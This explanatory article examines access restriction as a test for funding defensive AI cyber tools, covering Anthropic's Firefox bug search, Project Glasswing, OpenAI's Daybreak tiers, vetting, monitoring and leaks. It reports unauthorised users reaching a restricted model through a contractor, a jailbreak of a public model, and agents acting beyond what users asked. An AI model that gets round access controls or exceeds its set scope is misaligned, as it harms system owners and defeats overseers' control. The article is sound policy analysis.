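# Restricting defensive AI tools to vetted defenders as a test for investment

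## What it means to judge a defensive AI tool by who can use it

A defensive AI tool is an AI model, or a system built on one, made to find, fix or block threats. Examples include programs that search software for security flaws and models that help design vaccines. Many of these tools can also help attackers, a property called dual use, which makes it harder to decide which tools to fund. One proposed answer is to judge a tool by who will be able to use it, not only by what it does.

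### A flaw in a browser

In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude Opus 4.6 search the current code of Mozilla's Firefox web browser. After twenty minutes, the model reported a memory error in the part of the browser that runs code from websites. Three researchers confirmed the error on the latest release and sent Mozilla a description and a proposed fix written by the model (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). By then, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Over two weeks, the search covered nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 reports, which included 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of these high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it had fixed in all of 2025.

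Each of the 22 flaws was then a zero-day, meaning that the software's maintainers did not know about it. Anthropic followed coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to maintainers and publishing details only after a fix or a deadline. Most of the patches, the code changes that remove the flaws, went out in Firefox 148. A patch protects only users who have installed it. For the rest, the flaw becomes an N-day, a publicly disclosed flaw that some systems have not yet patched. The time between a fix becoming visible and its installation is called the patch gap. Attackers can exploit this gap by patch diffing, which means comparing the software before and after a fix to locate the flaw. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, this is why the organisation ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after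 a fix ships.

An intruder also needs an exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to do something the browser should prevent, such as reading files on the victim's computer. Ben Asher and colleagues asked the model to write exploits for the flaws it had found. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two that worked, but only in a test environment without the sandbox, which separates a compromised web page from the rest of the machine. The researchers concluded that defenders had the advantage for now, but that it was unlikely to last very long.

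Two months later, some evidence emerged for the second half of that claim. Mozilla published a sample of bugs found with newer AI models, mainly Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted that model to a handful of organisations under Project Glasswing, as The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reported. Several of the bugs offered a way out of the browser's sandbox. An attacker would first need a separate bug to get inside the sandbox, so none of these was a complete attack, but the exploits in March had lacked this kind of component.

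Who else could have run the same search matters as much as what it found. The public could use Opus 4.6, but only through a service that Anthropic could monitor and shut off for a given customer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters for download and cannot recall them or supervise the people who run them.

Whether all this leaves browser users safer depends on the offense-defense balance, which here means how much attackers gain relative to defenders from a given technology or level of spending. The term comes from international relations, where scholars used it to assess how likely states were to fight. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists several things people use it to measure, including money spent, damage done, leverage over a rival and the nuisance of remembering thirty passwords. Lohn doubts that one definition could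 cover them all, and argues that the useful question is how AI shifts the balance from where it is now. A funder can likewise ask whether one more tool would help defenders more than attackers without first settling which side is ahead.

### The access criterion

The access criterion favours funding a defensive project when someone can limit the tool's use so that defenders gain more than attackers.

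Restricting a defensive AI tool to vetted users is worthwhile only if the limit can be enforced and gives defenders a larger advantage over attackers than open release would. The second condition matters because limits also reduce the tool's value to defenders. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that open release of a flaw-finding tool would be worth 10 to defenders and 9 to attackers, and that restricting it to a hundred approved firms would cut those figures to 4 and 1. The defenders' margin would rise from 1 to 3. But if attackers could still get 4 out of the tool, through stolen accounts or a rival's similar model, the margin would drop to zero and open release would have been better. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes the same tension. A fully closed model reduces misuse but can narrow the defensive benefit and make it depend on a vendor's private decisions,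 while a widely available one speeds up defenders but also makes it easier for attackers to experiment. The paper suggests verified access for defensive users as a middle position, with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber as its example.

A vetted defender is a person or organisation that a provider has checked and approved to use restricted capabilities. What vetted defenders can achieve depends on their head start, the time during which they have a capability that attackers lack. It also depends on coverage, the share of exposed systems that a restricted program protects, directly or through their suppliers. Suppliers can greatly extend coverage. In the Firefox case, reports to one organisation led to fixes for hundreds of millions of users.

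Investment means any resource that someone commits to building a defensive tool or getting it to defenders. It includes grants, equity stakes, computing credits and staff time. Staff time can be the scarcest of these. Mozilla, for example, needed code from more than 100 people to deal with the large number of bugs it faced that spring. Investors' influence over who uses the tool varies widely depending on the form of investment.

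### Purpose, access and help to attackers

Who can use a tool is a separate question from whether its purpose is defensive, and the second question is often harder. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) goes through cases where well-informed people find the answer obvious but disagree about what it is. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country behind it has less to fear from retaliation and so more freedom to strike first. Vaccines look even safer, but an aggressor could deny them to the other side, in which case access is what turns the vaccine into a weapon. Nielsen worries about these disagreements because funders already make decisions based on such labels.

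Who can use a tool is closer to a matter of fact than what the tool is for. It depends on whether users have to log in, who approves their accounts, and whether anyone outside the company has a copy of the weights. A tool with a good purpose can still do badly on access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes AI as dual use on two levels: people can use a system as it stands for good or bad ends, and they can also modify a system designed only for good ends. Defensive design therefore offers little protection once an attacker can download the model and retrain it.

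A third question is whether building the tool makes attackers more capable even if the tool never leaks. Published methods and findings can both help them. In their account of the Firefox work, Ben Asher and colleagues explained "task verifiers", programs that check whether an AI agent has achieved its goal, and said their advice should apply to any language model. Attackers can follow that advice too. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, notes that every disclosure that helps defenders also informs attackers.

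The three questions have different answers for the Firefox search. Its purpose was defensive. The public could use the model but couldn't see the findings until the fixes shipped. The work probably helped attackers a little by showing publicly how cheaply a commercial model could find serious flaws. On the access criterion, then, the private reporting and the patching look like better investments than the model.

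### Where the idea comes from

The oldest source for judging a technology by who holds it is a short passage in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom thought bans on commercially attractive technologies would never be fully effective, so he proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protective ones arrive first. He called this differential technological development. In biology, it meant promoting vaccines and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it meant deploying defences before many independent powers had offensive capabilities, because a technology that many actors share is extremely hard to contain. He counted advances that help both sides equally as neutral, "unless done by countries we identify as responsible". That exception makes the value of an advance depend on who holds it, which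 is an early form of the access criterion. It also requires somebody to decide who is responsible, which has remained a difficulty for the idea.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the passage into a proposal for governing innovation and named government research funders and philanthropies among its possible users. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps the argument under a new name. Anders Sandberg, a co-author, describes three kinds of technology worth hurrying. Safety technologies modify a risky technology, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. Defensive technologies reduce its risk without modifying it, and substitutes deliver the same benefit with less danger, as solar power does. In his *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg expects the approach to work best where the protective technology acts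 directly on the harm, and less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict.

This is a serious limitation for AI tools. A language model that reads code is highly general-purpose, and no funder can speed up the defensive version and delay the offensive one when both are the same file. A provider can still adjust who gets the model and when. But another of Sandberg's points is a problem for the funder here. He observes that a protective technology needs only one willing backer, so it can survive even if all the others misjudge it. Keeping a capability restricted, by contrast, requires every developer who has it to hold back, because one open release makes it available despite the others' restraint.

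Shevlane's structured access lets people use a model through a controlled service without giving them the model itself. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls or building a copy that lacks them. An early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an interface, with rules that allowed some uses, forbade others and left the rest to case-by-case review.

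Shevlane argues for lending the tool instead of publishing it, on the grounds that technical know-how has no "sweet spot" at which a user knows enough to do only good with it. Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and got the full chatbot. Published information also spreads easily, and its author can't take it back.

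Developers can build some access controls into the model itself. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) treats training separate models for different users as the gold standard, but too expensive for most purposes. The paper's cheaper method, GRAM, isolates knowledge of sensitive subjects such as virology and cybersecurity within a single model. The experiments used models with at most 5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

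Critics of structured access usually complain that it concentrates power in AI companies. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could make the access decisions, and that open release lets each person use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it. This is a fair point about what sharing achieves, but it offers less to people who are denied access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a country whose adversaries attack with frontier models while its own defenders cannot get anything equivalent because of price, infrastructure or another state's export decision.

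### Differential access

Structured access is a way to keep control of a tool while others use it, but it leaves open who those users should be. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, addressed that question for cybersecurity in a 2025 report on differential access, which means shaping who gets a capability, and when, so that defenders benefit more than attackers. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, a companion memo for governments, restates the report's three approaches.

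Promote Access is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer releases them widely, sometimes with open weights, and may add early-access schemes or subsidies for the defenders it most wants to reach. This makes sense when freely available models can already do the same things, because withholding the capabilities would hurt defenders and barely slow anyone else.

Manage Access suits the middle of the range and uses identity checks and tiers of access. In the report's example, makers of major operating systems and security products get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and researchers can use the model to write a proof-of-concept exploit but not to plan a campaign against a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary safeguarded version.

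Deny by Default is for capabilities that would let a poorly resourced hacker operate at the level of a state, or that could find and exploit flaws faster than the disclosure process can handle. Only a few closely monitored defenders get access, or the operator keeps the system to itself and runs test attacks on other organisations' behalf.

To choose among the three, a developer considers the model's capability, its own goals, and how mature and how critical the candidate defenders are. Capability is a proxy for risk, scored from 0 (no skill) to 6 (a well-resourced state). A model's highest score in any area of cyber skill is its overall score, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5. The proxy is rough because it leaves out how the gains are split between attackers and defenders. A high score is therefore a reason to tighten access, but it isn't evidence that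 a project passes the access criterion.

Even Deny by Default gives some defenders access, to avoid what IAPS calls an offensive overhang. Adversaries can steal a model, build their own, or use open models just behind the frontier. If defenders have had no access in the meantime, they will be unprepared for the new capability, so refusing everyone is also risky. IAPS criticises developers for setting limits based on a capability's worst uses without asking whether important defenders could adopt it safely. It also concedes that tight limits tend to favour rich organisations over water utilities, schools and hospitals, so it would give priority to software suppliers and security firms whose work protects others.

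### Four ways to limit access

In practice, providers limit access in four main ways.

- In a vetted-user program, the provider checks applicants and opens restricted capabilities only to those it approves.
- A developer can release outputs instead of the tool, handing over patches or findings, or, as DeepMind did early in the COVID-19 pandemic, protein structures that its AlphaFold 2 model had predicted.
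- With closed model weights, the parameters stay on servers that the developer controls, and users reach the model only through a service.
- Tiered access to biological tools and data ties what a researcher can obtain to how dangerous the material is and which checks the researcher has passed.

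## How vetting programs admit and supervise defenders

In a vetted-user program, the provider judges the person making a request, because the request alone often doesn't show what that person intends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone who wants to patch them or someone who wants to break into a system that runs the code. Blocking the request stops both people, and OpenAI conceded that such restrictions had created friction for good-faith work. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked by Claude one morning and approved for Anthropic's verification program by that afternoon.

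### How the two main programs grew

Anthropic began with a short list of organisations that it chose itself. On April 7, 2026, it announced Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company had no plans to make this model generally available. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project.

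In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose partners based on how much damage a successful attack on their code could do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new partners were suppliers whose code other organisations rely on, and others ran power, water or healthcare services. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access to the model.

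Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the filters on its public Opus and Sonnet models for approved security professionals. On October 6, it relaunched the program with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Glasswing members move to the highest tier.

In February, OpenAI started a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, based on identity checks, and an invitation-only route for researchers who needed more permissive models. In April, it limited a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders. The web summary *Principles for Balancing AI Cyber Capabilities and Risks* describes the program at that stage as scaling to thousands. In August, OpenAI split access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work.

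GPT-6 Cyber followed on November 5. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that OpenAI would first offer it to a small number of approved customers because of what it could do in the wrong hands. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research set-up. OpenAI rated the model's cyber capabilities Critical on the company's own risk scale, up from High for its previous cyber model.

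The table lists the conditions for each level of access in late 2026. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. A red team is a group that does this work, often while imitating a real adversary. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use the model without a person signing in.

| Level of access | Who can apply | Work it opens | Main conditions |
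|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Identity or business check; multi-factor sign-in; new API keys every seven days; no default cap on users |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development, offensive tools | Evidence of past work; staff background checks; company-controlled devices; at most 75 users |
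| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Red Team controls plus single sign-on and malware protection; review with the US government; at most 25 users |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations, governments | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, testing of patches | Identity or business check; physical security key for individuals |
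| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses | Penetration testing, exploit development, vulnerability research | Separate approval; stronger verification; single sign-on |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations | Advanced vulnerability research with a stronger model | Further approval for this model; by default, API use only from listed internet addresses |

### From application to decision

Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an independent researcher who looks for flaws in open-source software, for example, needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and a phone, since the company may ask for a live selfie. The researcher describes the work, accepts the terms and should hear back within two days. Defense Access is the highest level of access an individual can get.

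OpenAI has stricter account requirements for the same researcher, who must register at least two secure sign-in methods, including a physical security key, before proving their identity. This turns off passwords and ordinary email recovery, so someone who loses every key may lose the account permanently. OpenAI warns applicants that completing all the steps does not guarantee approval.

Organisations must provide more evidence for higher tiers of access. Anthropic asks every organisation for its legal name, address and registration number. A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access must also show one recognised credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for a flaw in the public vulnerability catalogue. A smaller firm without one can apply if it has been in business for a year, employs at least two certified testers, publishes information about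 its services and supplies a recent client reference, a contract or a redacted test report. In-house teams must name their leader, give their headcount and document their company's security program. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and usually doesn't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

The company aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews. It sets no such target for Specialized Access. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get that tier while they wait, and anyone it turns down can reapply after seven days.

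An organisation applying to OpenAI fills in a form and then goes through a business check run by Persona, an identity-verification company. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a second, internal review of eligibility and suitability before OpenAI approves the organisation for Blue, Red or both. OpenAI considers the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, among other factors. The second of these gives OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI also tells applicants that a purchase or commercial contract alone does not guarantee access.

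Vetting programs can reject honest, competent and fully identified applicants for reasons that have little to do with their conduct. According to an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers the legal environment in which an organisation operates, including the risk that someone could compel it to provide access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass on or repurpose the capabilities. OpenAI has tightened its restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions, according to FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*.

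### What approval unlocks

On most services from both companies, approval relaxes the safeguards only after an administrator assigns the access to particular staff or projects. In OpenAI's Codex coding app, the user must also switch Daybreak on, and requests made with it off get the ordinary safeguards.

System-level safeguards outside the model can screen and block requests, and the model itself is trained to refuse some. When OpenAI launched the two tiers in August, Daybreak Blue removed the system-level safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol but kept its trained refusals. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

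OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test in which the company gave its models requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login, and counted how many they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and researchers had complained about its persistent refusals.

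On these figures, Blue gave a defender almost nothing extra for offensive work, so its benefit has to come from defensive tasks, which the test did not cover. A mistaken approval for Blue would also have given an attacker much less than one for Red. A funder told that a tool is open to "vetted users" should therefore ask which tier those users are in.

Some work remains off limits to everyone. When the security company Cycode joined Anthropic's earlier program, it said that Anthropic prohibited activities such as writing ransomware and would not adjust those blocks for anyone. Anthropic could relax its blocks on dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability. The current rules ban extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage and election interference in every tier. They also ban any request with stated malicious intent, though this will not catch attackers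 who hide their intent. Safeguards in other fields, such as biology, are unchanged.

The filters still block some legitimate work by mistake. Anthropic warns approved users that the filters may block work their tier allows. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

Initial approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems, or independent research within the rules. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs Anthropic's further approval for each service. In the standard arrangement, the firm's own staff run the model and the client sees only the finished report or patch. OpenAI has a similar partner program, described in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), in which partners including Accenture, IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike keep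 access to the underlying models instead of passing it to customers. Such firms can extend a program's coverage well beyond its members, but the provider then depends on them to know their customers.

### What the checks can and cannot establish

Vetting is good at confirming existing facts about an applicant. A passport and a selfie can link an account to a person, and a registration number can link it to a company. Accreditations, published research and credits for past discoveries show that the applicant has done similar work before. These checks make it harder to apply under a false name and give the provider someone to hold responsible if things go wrong.

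These checks reveal much less about intent. A qualified tester with a clean record who plans to sell the next serious flaw they find to criminals would pass all of them. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and it also relies on other safeguards. Permission is almost as hard to verify as intent. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, but a confirmation given at application can't show whether a later test was approved.

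Much of the vetting also falls to the applicant's employer. When an organisation applies for Red Team Access, it attests that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices. Anthropic can enforce some of the other conditions through software, for example by keeping a workspace inactive until its sign-in settings comply. Red Team and Specialized Access go only to people on the team named in the application, but Defense Access on Anthropic's Team plan applies to every user in the organisation. A "vetted defender" may therefore be someone whom nobody outside the organisation has checked.

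Someone other than the vetted defender may also use an approved account. In an email to members, reposted on bubbles.town, OpenAI acknowledged that approved accounts could become more attractive targets because they give access to more capable and permissive models. It therefore required physical security keys, which a thief can't steal with a phishing email. OpenAI first set a deadline of September 1 for individual members, then extended it to October 1 for existing ones.

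A hardware passkey proves that somebody had it at sign-in. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out that programs can't call the model automatically if every call needs the key, because a person has to be there to use it, but that if only the first call needs it, an intruder can steal the session that follows. Unauthorised users reached Mythos despite its restrictions. For organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through the API, OpenAI also checks the internet address, which should make a stolen key less useful elsewhere.

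Approved users often start an AI agent and leave it to work. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse, meaning that the agent may do something its user never asked for. Identity checks do not address this risk, because an honest customer's agent can also break into the wrong system. OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak customers to use a mode in which an automated reviewer checks actions that need elevated permissions. It also recommends keeping agents away from sensitive production systems and the open internet. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the newer model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

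### The price in monitoring

Vetting can't predict what a member will do after approval, so the provider has to monitor how members use the models. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default people review the cases that its automated systems flag. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the October program as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without their usual filters.

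Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. It can also remove an organisation for serving customers without approval. An organisation that exceeds its tier's user limit in Anthropic's developer console loses program access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. An error by OpenAI forced some members of its program to verify again. OpenAI apologised, but it reviewed their new applications under its current rules and did not promise to restore their access.

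Monitoring is unusually risky for a security team because its sessions can contain proprietary code, details of internal systems and unfixed flaws, all of which an attacker would want. Large customers have some ways to reduce this risk. Anthropic lets organisations that are already exempt from data retention for its Fable or Mythos models keep that exemption for internal work in the program. It also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. OpenAI has a system called Private Safety Processing, which The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) describes as a way to detect misuse while protecting customers' data from exposure. Organisations that want to use GPT-6 Cyber through the API without data retention generally have to set up this system.

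Independent researchers had less protection. In late October, OpenAI emailed Daybreak Blue members that it would train its models on their sessions from November 29. The change applied to personal accounts but not to business and enterprise customers. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (2026), it caused anger because OpenAI would use the sessions even when the setting that allows training on a user's conversations was off. The stricter account security that members had to turn on automatically switched that setting off.

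OpenAI's stated purpose was to improve its protections against cyber misuse. Sessions from real defenders could help a filter distinguish their work from an attacker's, which could reduce the refusals they complain about. But the members had joined under different terms, and some of them may owe confidentiality to the people whose software they test. After the criticism, OpenAI sent a second email promising a separate opt-out for these sessions. Le Fil IA's *OpenAI prévoit d'entraîner ses modèles sur les données des sessions de cybersécurité* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not explain in the email how the opt-out would work.

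Data terms like these affect how many defenders a program reaches. If careful researchers stay away because they can't risk exposing a client's code, the program loses some of the people its operators most want to admit. A funder who pays for a researcher's access should read the data terms before the list of features.

### A small cohort or broad verified access

Anthropic and OpenAI started from different views of how many defenders to admit. Anthropic argued for a small group, saying it did not yet know how to admit a large one safely. In June, it said that general release of Mythos-level capabilities would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. But it did not think a small group was enough. It expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and it thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations,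 researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion from a similar forecast. In February, it predicted that many capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, so it wanted to get its own models to defenders early. The first of the five pillars in its *Cybersecurity Action Plan* is "democratizing cyber defense". In August, it wrote of getting its best models to trusted defenders everywhere before attackers could use AI at scale. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page now advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders.

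A program with about 200 members lets the provider look closely at each one and give priority to suppliers, but the provider has to guess which organisations matter most, and many others are left out. Broad access reaches hospitals' own security staff and the lone maintainer of an obscure but important library, but the provider has to work through applications in a couple of days and will approve some people it shouldn't.

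Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the two companies as already converging on selective access in June. By the autumn, they had partly swapped positions. Individuals can now apply to Anthropic for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2, a later model in the family that Anthropic had offered to about 50 organisations in April. At OpenAI, individuals can get relaxed safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, but relaxed safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 models require Daybreak Red, which individuals can't currently apply for.

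So the breadth of access seems to depend more on the capability than on the company. Both companies now offer defensive help to many people and reserve the strongest offensive functions for a few organisations. This resembles the tiered scheme that IAPS proposed in 2025, and it suits the access criterion better than a single yes-or-no decision about a whole model. Tiering also makes a program's reach harder to judge from outside, because a program with many members may give them only the weaker functions.

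### Who controls the list

For now, the companies that sell the models mostly decide who counts as a defender. According to Axios, organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and security firms that once competed on talent and data now also compete on access to models. Restricting access also lets the companies charge for a capability that they consider too dangerous to sell openly. Anthropic charges Glasswing members for Mythos Preview once their credits run out, at $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) read and $125 per million written. This gives the company a financial interest in whom it admits, though it does not make its choices wrong. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from industry and government, might be the ideal home for large security projects like Glasswing in the medium term.

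Governments can overrule the companies' choices. In early June, the *Financial Times* reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access to Mythos Preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos-class technology that blocks high-risk requests, and offered Glasswing members an upgrade to Mythos 5.

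Three days later, on June 12, the US government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either new model, on national-security grounds. Anthropic disabled the models for all its customers, including Americans, presumably because it had no reliable way to sort ordinary users by citizenship.

Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos were among those that kept access to the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA lost it, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin concluded that the export rule, not merit, explained who still had access. ENISA would be a strong candidate under almost any test of who is a defender, and it had already passed Anthropic's, but it kept its access for less than three weeks.

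Hale (2026) reported in *'Way out of line'* that by June 24 the government faced a lawsuit over the order's restriction on foreign access. The shutdown had ended by August 21, when Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could scan their code with Mythos 5 and said that Fable 5 had made the underlying model broadly available.

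The US government has kept a role in deciding who gets Specialized Access, the most powerful tier, and Anthropic now reviews each new application with it. In October, Anthropic said the two were still working to increase the number of eligible organisations in the US and abroad. A funder who supports defenders outside the United States therefore has to consider the government's role in admission as well as Anthropic's, although only Anthropic signs the contract.

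## How restricted tools reach people who were not approved

A provider can vet every applicant carefully and still lose control of a tool, because many people besides the applicants handle it. Contractors work inside the provider's systems. At approved organisations, staff sign in to the tool and software stores access keys. Some account holders sell their access, and a customer who can install a tool can usually copy it. Restricted tools and information have leaked at each of these points. The leaks varied widely in how much harm they did and in whether anyone could stop them afterwards.

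### The provider's contractors

A handful of people in a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later, relying on documents and one unnamed person. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) noted that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

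The group used a channel on Discord, a chat service, to gather information about unreleased AI models. One member's job at an Anthropic contractor gave the group part of what it needed, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026). The group then guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The leak therefore involved an insider at one outside company and an earlier breach at another, and stricter vetting of the organisations in Project Glasswing would not have prevented either.

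The group used Mythos regularly, though reportedly not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Its members reportedly said they were motivated by curiosity. This may well be true, but screenshots the group chose can't show everything it did with the model.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos through a vendor's environment. It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that vendor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) described the incident as a failure of the vendor's security as much as of Anthropic's control over its model. The distinction matters for deciding who has to fix the problem, but an attacker could use Mythos either way.

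More worryingly, the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report. Providers rely on monitoring to catch what vetting misses, but Anthropic had not cut off these outsiders after two weeks of regular use.

Some later evidence is reassuring. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers malicious operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None of them used Mythos. Anthropic also saw no attempts to train a rival model on Mythos's answers, although it found many such campaigns against its public models. These findings fit the Discord group's account of itself. But they cover only what Anthropic detected, and the outsiders in that group used the model for some time before anyone stopped them.

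David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access. He also argued that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. The claim about China is a reasonable guess about what a state could do, but the incident is not evidence that China did it.

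A similar claim surfaced in June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict its newest models to Americans. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the government gave the order partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group this was, how it got in or how the White House had learned of it. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the order.

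Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) instead describes a suspicion that the group had used a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that Amazon had discovered. That jailbreak worked on the public model, Fable 5, so using it would not have required a leak from the restricted program. The June reports rely on anonymous sources and give two versions of the allegation, so they are weak evidence that outsiders reached the restricted model a second time.

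### An approved organisation's staff and credentials

Microsoft has shared sensitive information with vetted companies for much longer than AI developers have. It created the Microsoft Active Protections Program in 2008 to give security firms details of a flaw before it publishes the patch. The firms sign a strict non-disclosure agreement and use the details to build protections into their own products. These protections give customers more time to test the patch before they install it.

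In March 2012, one of these firms leaked details of a critical Windows flaw. Two days after Microsoft released a patch, it learned of public code that could use the flaw to knock unpatched systems out of service. Wee (2012) wrote in *Proof of concept code available for MS12-020* that the code appeared to match details Microsoft had given its partners. eWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group* reported that the code had turned up on a Chinese-language forum. On May 3, Microsoft (2012) removed a member of the program, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, and announced that the company had breached its agreement.

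How much the leak helped attackers depends partly on when it happened. eWeek wrote that the leak gave hackers what they needed before Microsoft could release a patch. Wee's dates suggest that the public code became known just after the patch, when attackers could already have started patch diffing. In that case, the leak mainly saved them work and shortened the time users had to install the fix. Wee also knew of no public code that could let an intruder run programs on the victim's machine, the worst thing the flaw allowed.

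Vetting did little here because DPTech was entitled to the information. Only a contract barred the company from passing it on, and the penalty for breaking that contract was losing access to future details. Microsoft investigated possible leaks from the program again in 2021, after attacks on its Exchange email servers, and in 2025, after attacks on its SharePoint software. These investigations are weaker evidence than the 2012 finding, since attackers sometimes find a flaw on their own at about the same time as its maker.

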